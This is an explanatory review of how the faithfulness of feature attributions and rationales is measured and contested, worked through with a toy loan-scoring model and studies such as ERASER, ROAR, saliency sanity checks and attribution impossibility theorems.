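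Two models can also agree on all the available data but disagree on other possible inputs. Oh and Jin imagine one chest X-ray model that reads signs of disease and another that reads how the patient was positioned. If sick and healthy patients are always positioned differently, both models make the same predictions at every hospital. An image of a sick patient in the position used for healthy patients would distinguish them, but researchers would have to create it, because it never appears in the data. Behavioural tests can therefore reveal more when researchers alter inputs than when they only collect them. Altering inputs can't distinguish the two loan programs, though, because they agree on all eight possible inputs.

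Even with access to a model's internals, researchers may find more than one explanation that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits (parts of a network) each reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms each matched the network's internal states. Gauderis and colleagues add that a network's layers need not correspond to meaningful steps, because designers can often spread the same computation over more layers or fewer. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, relative to a set of data and a chosen measure of error.

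*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a language model explaining its own answers could pass every behavioural test even if the computation that produces the explanation never uses the real cause of the answer.

### Three measures applied to the loan model

Most measures in use are behavioural. Two of the best known come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Both apply to a rationale R, a subset of the input picked out as the basis of the decision:

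sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

Here f is the model's score for the output it gave. If the rationale was enough for the decision, keeping it alone should barely lower the score, so a low sufficiency figure is good. If the model depended on the rationale, removing it should lower the score a lot, so a high comprehensiveness figure is good. For the applicant who scores 90, with a feature set to 0 when removed, the results are:

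| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Long employment | 20 | 0 |
| No missed payments | 60 | 20 |
| Long employment and guarantor | 20 | 60 |
| Long employment and no missed payments | 0 | 20 |
| All three | 0 | 80 |

Of the single-feature rationales, employment scores better on sufficiency and the payment record scores better on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, since employment was sufficient for the approval but not necessary. The two measures also rank the two-feature rationales in the table differently.

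The last row shows why the length of a rationale matters. Listing the entire input gets the best possible result on both measures but explains nothing. When a method scores every word, *ERASER* keeps only the highest-scoring ones, and sets their number to the average length of the human rationales for that dataset. *ERASER* also averages the results over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and says the best way to measure faithfulness is an open question.

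For attributions, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a measure called infidelity:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

I is a change to the input, φ is the list of attributions, and φ · I is the fall in score that the attributions predict for that change. In the loan model, this is the sum of the attributions of whichever features are removed. The rest of the formula compares the prediction with the actual fall and squares the error, so lower is better. The result depends on which changes the evaluator includes:

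| Features removed | Infidelity of 0, 0, 20 | Infidelity of 30, 30, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 600 |
| All three together | 3,600 | 0 |
| Every combination, equally weighted | 1,029 | 514 |

Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 20, as the single-removal attributions predict. The Shapley values are wrong by 30 points each for employment and the guarantor, so their average squared error is (900 + 900 + 0) / 3 = 600. Removing all three features together lowers the score by 80. The Shapley values add up to 80 and have no error, while the single-removal attributions add up to only 20, an error of 60. But the all-feature test is very weak, because any three numbers that add up to 80 pass it, including 0, 0 and 80.

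Averaging over every combination introduces a distortion. The attributions with the lowest error are then 22.5, 22.5 and 12.5, with an infidelity of 321. Yet removing the payment record lowers the score by exactly 20 points, whatever else the applicant has. The best-scoring explanation misstates this effect because doing so reduces its errors elsewhere.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the evaluator's choice of changes determines which explanation is best. Occlusion is best when features are removed one at a time, the gradient when the changes are very small, and Shapley values when combinations of features are weighted in a particular way.

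They also measure max-sensitivity, the most an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. A perfect score is worthless by itself, because a method that gives the same explanation for every input would get one. Smoothing, which averages the explanations of nearby inputs, often improves both measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that the real trade-off is between accuracy at the input itself and accuracy averaged over nearby inputs, and that stability and accuracy are not strictly opposed.

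### One requirement with several choices left open

Shanklin and colleagues offer an account of why these measures conflict. They describe a measure by three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment rule specifies which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule combines the results into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in this form, including the following four:

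| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The input after each chosen change | The predicted fall in score should match the actual fall | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random sets of features replaced, all of one size | Larger summed attributions should go with larger falls | Correlation |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score should stay high | None needed |
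| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score should fall | None needed |

Each rewritten measure ranks explanations the same way as the original. Shanklin and colleagues also build a model with four yes-or-no features and three explanations of one output, and show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation as the most faithful. They argue that the measures are versions of a single requirement that leaves some choices open, and that anyone who uses a measure must justify those choices based on the setting.

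Their argument starts from the premise that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and that nobody can judge accuracy without a definite claim. This is hard to dispute, since even on the graded view an explanation must claim something to be 80% accurate.

The next premise is that rationales and attributions do not make a definite claim. The loan model supports this, because the rationale "long employment" is true if it means that employment was enough and false if it means that employment was necessary. Shanklin and colleagues limit their argument to these two formats, and other explanations can be definite. The counterfactual "you would have been refused with neither long employment nor a guarantor" is one example, and a bank could likewise write "your employment alone would have been enough". If rationales and attributions were stated as full claims, some of the conflict between measures would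 disappear, although someone would still have to decide what counts as being without a feature.

They also hold that the measures share one standard of accuracy, which is how the model's score at the input compares with its score at other inputs. If so, the measures differ only in which interpretation of an explanation they test, and they are neither rival concepts of faithfulness nor imperfect measurements of one quantity. The loan model helps rule out imperfect measurement. Its figures involve no sampling or estimation, so better measurement could not make sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree.

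The case against rival concepts is weaker, because the framework covers only measures that test an explanation against the model's scores. It excludes measures that involve examining the model's internals or retraining it, so the measures it covers were bound to share a standard. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that someone who required the model to compute its decision in the way the explanation describes would be disputing the concept itself. The employment-first and guarantor-first programs show that this dispute is real, because even after a bank has specified its claim and comparisons, a statement can be behaviourally faithful to both programs but mechanistically faithful to only one. The argument therefore supports a single requirement for behavioural measures, but not for faithfulness in general.

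Sun reports that training language models to do better on one measure of faithfulness for their reasoning text did not consistently improve their results on others, and concludes that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. This result does not decide between the two accounts, because we would also expect it if the measures reflected different ways of completing one requirement.

The final step is to let the setting determine how to complete the requirement. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete", but they proposed completing it differently. In their view, for an explanation to be faithful, the causal story people take from it should be true of the model. If applicants generally read "long employment" as a necessary condition when it was only a sufficient one,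 the rationale misleads them. Human approval is still not part of the test, because people's reading determines only what the explanation means, and the model determines whether it is true. Shanklin and colleagues agree that the reading matters, but they want the evaluator to justify it by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

### Choosing the reasons for refusing credit

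Their case study is the US adverse action notice, which gives the principal reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's official interpretation requires these reasons to be accurate and forbids leaving out any principal reason. In 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test, a separate provision of the same regulation, but kept the duty to give notice.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons given in a notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. The procedure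 therefore contains a faithfulness measure, although its designers did not describe it as one, and the choices in that measure need justification as they would in any other.

One choice is which reference profile to compare the applicant with. The Wells Fargo researchers' example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature, although their procedure permits others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and applicants need to learn where they fell short of qualifying, not how they differ from an excellent borrower. One of the regulator's examples also uses applicants who only just passed as the comparison.

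This argument rules out some references but may leave more than one. In the loan model, someone with none of the three advantages scores 10. The lowest score that leads to approval is 70, which an applicant can reach with long employment alone or with a guarantor alone. These two borrowers are equally close to the threshold, but using the first as the reference produces a notice that cites only the refused applicant's lack of long employment, while using the second produces one that cites only the lack of a guarantor.

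The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

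That supports ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve. But this rule fails when either of two faults alone triggers the same penalty. Correcting one fault then changes nothing, so the rule gives neither any weight, just as single removal gives zero to both employment and the guarantor. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. Sharing out joint effects avoids counting them twice, but the aim of helping applicants is a reason to point to whatever is worth correcting, and the law does not specify which should prevail. They also leave the assessment and aggregation rules in this procedure for later work. So in their own example, the setting determines part of one component out of three, and it helps more with excluding bad choices than with identifying the right one.

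### Two checkable conditions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more compact definition. An attribution is faithful, relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance, if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance. The second, validity, is that the interventions are of a kind that appeared in the model's training or that its developers specifically prepared it for.

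If the interventions on the loan model are all the ways of removing one or more features, the single-removal attributions are wrong by up to 60 points and the Shapley values by up to 30. The attributions 20, 20 and 20 are wrong by at most 20 points, which is the smallest maximum error that any three numbers can achieve. With a tolerance below 20 points, this applicant therefore has no faithful attribution. Testing for agreement can thus show that the format is unsuitable, which ranking explanations cannot do because it always ranks some explanation first.

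Removing words or features can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, a problem that validity addresses but infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness do not. Madsen and colleagues avoid it by training their own language model, Steerling-8B, with some words hidden, so that a missing word is an ordinary input for it. Most existing models had no such training, so many post-hoc explanations cannot meet the definition, which suits the paper's case for building explanations into models from the start.

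The two conditions leave open the choices that Shanklin and colleagues describe, because someone still has to choose the interventions and the tolerance. The attributions 0, 0 and 20 agree perfectly with the loan model if features are only removed one at a time, while 30, 30 and 20 agree perfectly if the only intervention is removing all three features. The conditions also do not apply directly to a rationale, because it contains no numbers from which to predict an effect.

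They also omit requirements that Madsen and colleagues themselves consider important and include in a longer definition of what they call inherent interpretability. That definition requires the variables named in an explanation to be part of the computation that produced the output. These variables must account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the unexplained remainder must be reported. The descriptions of the variables must also be correct. For example, an internal variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. An attribution could perfectly predict what happens when someone changes that variable, and a reader would still believe that only sports had mattered.

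## How feature attributions are tested and how they fare

Anyone can check an attribution for the loan model against its formula, but a neural network has no formula that a person could use this way, so researchers test its attributions indirectly. They remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, erase what the model has learned to see whether the explanation changes, or construct a case where they already know the answer. Most of the early tests used image classifiers, for which attributions are shown as heat maps, often called saliency maps.

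### Deletion and insertion curves

In a deletion test, a program removes features in the order of their attributions, most important first, and records the model's score after each removal. If the order is right, the score should fall early. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so the score should rise early. Averaging the scores over all steps gives a single number for each test.

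For the loan applicant who scores 90, three orders give these results:

| Order, most important first | Scores during deletion | Average fall (higher is better) | Scores during insertion | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, guarantor, payment record | 90, 30, 10 | 47 | 70, 70, 90 | 77 |
| Payment record, employment, guarantor | 70, 70, 10 | 40 | 30, 90, 90 | 70 |
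| Employment, payment record, guarantor | 90, 70, 10 | 33 | 70, 90, 90 | 83 |

The last order does worst on deletion and best on insertion. Employment and the guarantor are substitutes, so the score drops quickly only when both are removed, but adding either one is enough to raise it.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found a similar conflict in a real network, which sorted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, a filter that marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. When they deleted the most important pixels first, either SHAP or the gradient multiplied by the input scored best, depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. When they deleted the least important pixels first, which produces the same images as insertion in reverse order,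 the ranking reversed and the edge detector scored best.

An edge detector gives its lowest values to large patches of plain colour. Replacing those patches with the average colour removes little that helps anyone recognise a frog or a truck, so the network's score stays high. A heat map that contains no information about the network can therefore do well on this test.

### Inputs unlike any in training

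A more serious problem affects every test that removes features from the input to an already trained model. A photograph with half its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the network's training data. If the score falls, the missing pixels may have been important, or the network may be unable to handle such an unusual picture.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 network correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original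 network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

The choice of replacement value matters for the same reason. Tomsett and colleagues filled the deleted pixels with the average colour or random colours, and this changed which attribution methods scored best. Researchers cannot tell beforehand which replacement will be least unusual for a particular network. LIME and many versions of SHAP also run the model on altered inputs, so the problem can affect the explanation as well as the test. A developer can also deliberately build a model that causes these methods to produce misleading explanations.

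### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They use each attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They train five networks from scratch on each altered dataset and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Because these networks were trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy should mean that information is missing. Removing the pixels that a good attribution method ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

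On three large image datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad did not help either, but two closely related methods did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of those values.

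Later experiments on CIFAR-10 partly confirmed these results. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that integrated gradients performed poorly despite satisfying their axioms, while Grad-CAM did well. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels selected using integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, and Grad-CAM again did better.

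The main objection to ROAR is that it tests retrained models, not the one the attributions describe. In the earlier bank example, the files record both whether an applicant has a guarantor and whether the bank holds the guarantor's phone number. The two entries always match, but the score uses only the guarantor entry, so a correct attribution ranks that entry highest. If researchers delete that column and retrain, the new model will learn to use the phone number entry and make the same decisions as before. ROAR would then count the correct attribution as a failure.

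Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and recommend removing different proportions of features to detect this. They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features on top. Without retraining, removing those 12 quickly reduced the model's accuracy, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the four informative features.

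They present this as a success for retraining, but their data suggests another reading. All 16 features shared a common source of noise. A least-squares model like theirs will generally give some weight to the 12 uninformative features, because it can use them to subtract the noise from the other four. The original model therefore did depend on them, which is why its accuracy fell. The retrained model learned to cancel the noise using the four features it had left. ROAR correctly identified where the information in the data was, but not what the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

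*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that retraining also gives the new network an extra cue, the positions of the missing pixels. If an attribution method accurately marks every bird, for example, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognise. Other researchers designed a variant called ROAD to reduce this effect.

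Song, Cha and Seo raise a further objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026). They blurred the heat maps before using them to remove pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

This appears to be because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. In an experiment on photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed half of each image without using a model to choose the pixels. When they removed scattered pixels, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy, because the pixels next to each gap showed nearly the same thing. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28%. Removing pixels according to a blurred map takes them out in clumps, which is more like removing the rectangle.

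This weakens the earlier good results. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse by design. Across the methods that Song and colleagues tested, the smoothness of the maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy. A high rank on ROAR is therefore not enough to show that a method describes the model. Smoothness may not fully explain the successful methods' results, however, since a method that correctly found compact objects would also produce smooth maps.

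Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Both later experiments used CIFAR-10 for this reason, and retraining a large language model for every attribution method would be impractical. Madsen and colleagues instead hide some words during the original training, which avoids both the unfamiliar inputs and the change of model, but this doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

### Randomising the model's weights

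An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new heat maps with the original. Second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised the labels but could not learn any real relationship between the images and the classes, so its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

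Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps stayed almost the same even after all the network's weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. A developer who used these maps to look for faults in a network would see nearly the same picture whether the network worked or not.

The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers, but the positive and negative values were so disrupted that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiply the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the object's shape appears in the map whatever the network computes. Someone judging the map by its appearance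 could easily accept an explanation of a network that had learned nothing.

Later work confirmed part of this and revised the rest. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication and found that integrated gradients maps then changed clearly when the network's weights were randomized. The same was true of every other method it tested that does not modify the gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original images could have confounded the test. If a photograph contains only one object, maps from a trained and an untrained network may look alike because there is only one thing to highlight. The study used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined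 the label and looked different from those of an untrained network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version of the test.

Guided backpropagation may therefore deserve less suspicion than it received in 2018, at least on some tasks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* explicitly accepts the principle behind the test, that an explanation should depend on the model. But *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats this dependence as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. In the loan model, for example, changing the 20 points for the payment record to 45 changes the applicant's single-removal attributions from 0, 0 and 20 to 0, 0 and 45. The method passes the test because it responds to the model's weights, but it still gives zero to the two features that decided the loan.

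Researchers sometimes draw a stronger conclusion than the test allows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a new image model, shows that its heat maps change when its weights are randomised, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result rules out a map that ignores the weights, but many inaccurate maps would also change when the weights are randomised.

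### Cases with a planted answer

For the images containing a digit and a shape, the researchers know which object determines the label. They can therefore mark an explanation right or wrong instead of inferring its quality from a change in score.

Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (2025) does this for tables of data. Each artificial dataset has 10,000 rows and 48 features. Up to 12 rules generate the labels, each using one to ten features, and the dataset records which rule and which features produced each label. The benchmark checks how many of the recorded features an explanation finds, how many others it wrongly includes, and whether it ranks the features in the right order. Moustafa has so far used it to compare LIME with Anchor, which explains a decision with a rule, but reports only general differences and no scores.

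The weakness of this approach is that the planted rules describe the data, and a model may learn something else. Moustafa generated 4,082 datasets, trained a standard model on each, and chose 11 that ranged from the worst model performance to the best. A model that predicts poorly has probably not learned the planted rules, so an explanation that accurately described its mistakes would score lower for not matching those rules.

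Correlated features cause the same trouble even when the model predicts perfectly. Suppose a researcher generates loan decisions from the guarantor entry and includes the matching phone-number entry in the data. A trained model could rely on either one and make no errors. If it relies on the phone number, an explanation that correctly identifies this will be marked wrong, while one that names the guarantor will be marked right.

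Researchers can avoid this by writing the model by hand, as with the loan formula, so that they know the correct explanation in advance. But such models are simple. Tomsett and colleagues could produce correct heat maps for comparison only for very simple models, and the results did not indicate what happened with more complex ones. Tests on simple models can therefore expose a clear defect in a method, but a method that passes may still fail on a large network.

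### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for matches that would occur by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining neural networks has the same kind of problem. It collects cases where methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For attributions, its main example is the work of Adebayo and colleagues. Its own experiments use probes, simple models trained to predict a property, such as whether a film review is positive, from the numbers inside a network. Researchers often take a probe's success as evidence that the network represents the property.

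The proposed check is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and see how often they do at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (number of random copies + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely match the result. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The first experiment compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with 100 copies that had random weights, to separate what the network computes from what was already in its input. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Probes on a random network can do well because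 the words themselves carry a lot of information, and some of it survives the random layers.

A third experiment shows that some results pass the check. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in a small language model, Pythia-160m. The representations of the words before the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end. The trained model's layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers.

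*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this check a low bar and proposes, more broadly, that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how they measure its errors. They would then report the remaining error, the uncertainty of the estimate, and the alternatives they have ruled out. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them.

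A small example shows why the last requirement matters. A network contains two internal switches, A and B, which both copy the input. Its output is on if either switch is on, the same "or" rule that caused trouble in the loan model. Keeping either switch alone reproduces the network's behaviour. The two explanations are equally short, so preferring the shorter one does not help. The researcher has to intervene, for instance by forcing A on while the input is off. The output then comes on, which an explanation containing only B cannot predict.

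Comparison with random networks suits probes better than attributions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests scoring each attribution by how well it correlates with the actual effects of changing the input. But an accurate method should score well on any network, including a random one. For example, if a model simply adds up weighted features, removing each feature in turn gives perfectly accurate attributions whatever the weights are. Every random copy would then score as well as the trained model, and p would be 1. This would correctly indicate that the score does not depend on training, but it would not be evidence against the attributions. The older check, whether the explanation itself changes when the network is randomized, is more informative for attributions.

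### How reliable the tests are

Because faithfulness tests disagree, some researchers have checked whether the tests themselves are reliable. Tomsett and colleagues ranked the attribution methods separately for each image, using the scores from one faithfulness test. They then measured how well the rankings agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychology. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than chance. Analysts often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. When they replaced pixels with random colours, no value exceeded 0.28.

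An average over 10,000 images can clearly separate two methods, but it does not reliably show which explanation to trust for a single new image. This matters to someone like a loan applicant, who receives only one explanation. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still drew on those results in 2026 when it advised researchers to use several different measures and report where these conflict.

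Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared six measures of faithfulness on text in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*. For one sentence from a film review, LIME's explanation ranked best of four by the share of words that had to be removed to change the decision, but worst by sufficiency. To decide which measures to trust, the researchers paired explanations from real attribution methods with random numbers and counted how often each measure rated the real explanation as more faithful.

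With BERT, the real explanation scored better on comprehensiveness in 77% of pairs and on sufficiency in 74%. It scored better in only 8% on a measure that just checks whether removing the top word changes the decision, mostly because the decision rarely changed and the two explanations tied. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only about five runs of the model each.

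These figures are hard to interpret, because guessing would be right half the time and random numbers are a weak baseline. The comparison also assumes that real methods are more faithful than random ones, which Hooker and colleagues' results put in doubt for images. A measure that scored random numbers higher in a quarter of pairs may have been wrong, or it may have detected some bad explanations. Some of the attribution methods also work by removing words, as the measures do, so both could share the same errors.

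More recent benchmarks remove words differently, but the disagreements remain. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, Dhaini and colleagues randomly blank out part of each word's numerical representation rather than deleting whole words, citing evidence that deletion gives inaccurate results. In their test on film reviews, plain gradients ranked first of eight methods on both measures but last on a third, which tracks how fast performance falls as the top words are dropped. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal values with those for a reference input, ranked first on that third measure. Dhaini and colleagues name DeepLIFT the most faithful method overall, although it led on only one of the four faithfulness measures in their table.

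Velmurugan and colleagues report that, for tabular data, changing the settings of a faithfulness test often changes its results. They warn that a score may then depend more on the test than on the explanation.

A faithfulness score can also change because the model has changed. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a language model to predict which rights applicants to the European Court of Human Rights alleged had been violated. They added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotyped associations. The penalty left the model's accuracy unchanged, but SHAP explanations scored worse on sufficiency in all five training runs. A control penalty that used shuffled word pairs, which had no meaningful connection to stereotypes, produced the same decline.

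El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the explanations less faithful. The penalty may instead have changed how the model reacts to text with most of the words missing, which is the input used to measure sufficiency. Either effect could explain the score, so comparing faithfulness scores between models requires a separate check of how each one handles incomplete inputs.

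## Whether black-box models should be explained or replaced

Someone whose loan or bail depends on a model usually gets one explanation, and faithfulness tests cannot reliably show whether that explanation is a good one. Rudin argues that organisations making such high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use inherently interpretable models instead. The argument has four premises:

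- An explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere.
- A reader cannot tell where.
- In high-stakes decisions, such errors are unacceptable.
- Interpretable models are often just as accurate.

### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who doesn't know which cases are wrong has no basis for trusting the explanation or the model.

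This holds for a surrogate model, which predicts an output for every input it covers. But an explanation can also claim less, just as a road map leaves out trees without implying that there are none. In the loan model, score = 10 + 60 × max(a, b) + 20 × c, the bank approves anyone with long employment (a) or a guarantor (b). That rule leaves out the payment record (c), yet it gives the same decision as the formula for all eight possible applicants. Rudin's reasoning implies that the bank should replace the formula with the rule, which is right if the bank only approves or refuses loans. If it also uses the score to set interest rates, it still needs the formula, and the rule is still a true explanation of its approvals. Oh and Jin cite philosophers of science who make a similar point about idealised scientific models, arguing that accuracy alone cannot measure their value.

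Even an accurate explanation can leave out too much to explain a decision. Rudin shows two heat maps of one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Both may correctly mark the parts of the image the network used, but neither explains why it labeled the photograph a husky rather than a flute.

### Whether a reader can find the errors

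A defendant who sees only an explanation cannot check it. Someone who can run the model can at least compare its output with the explanation's prediction, although this misses explanations that predict the right output from the wrong features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Anyone with the formula could settle the matter, but the company keeps it secret. That secrecy, rather than the simplicity of ProPublica's linear model, prevents readers from finding any error in the explanation.

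For some popular attribution methods, though, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that users cannot answer certain common questions from the attribution scores alone. One such question is how the output would respond if one feature changed moderately. For example, an applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, or a doctor might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

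The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the model could be any of a rich set of functions. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition because they can behave one way near the input and almost any other way further from it.

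Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attributions satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour, such as a score that falls as income rises, in the hardest model that has it. Specificity is the chance of correctly ruling out the behaviour in the hardest model that lacks it. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so the attributions are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

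A small example shows why. Three banks score applicants only on how much they already owe, and each gives 20 points to someone with no debt. An applicant who owes £40,000 scores 60 at all three:

| How the bank scores debt | Attribution of debt | Score after repaying £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 point per £1,000 | 40 | 59 |
| Adds 2 points per £1,000 up to £20,000, then nothing | 40 | 60 |
| Adds 2 points per £1,000 up to £30,000, then subtracts 2 per £1,000 | 40 | 62 |

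With no debt as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution to be 60 − 20 = 40 at every bank. But repaying £1,000 lowers the score at one bank, raises it at another and makes no difference at the third. The general proof similarly constructs a model with any chosen attribution and any chosen behaviour near the input, by adjusting what the model does further away.

A zero attribution is no safer to interpret. For a rich set of models, a Shapley value near zero does not imply that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers made this inference, concluding from such values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival results.

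The theorem describes the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues first analysed a very simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x with a random a. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions revealed which direction of change would raise the output and which features mattered. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

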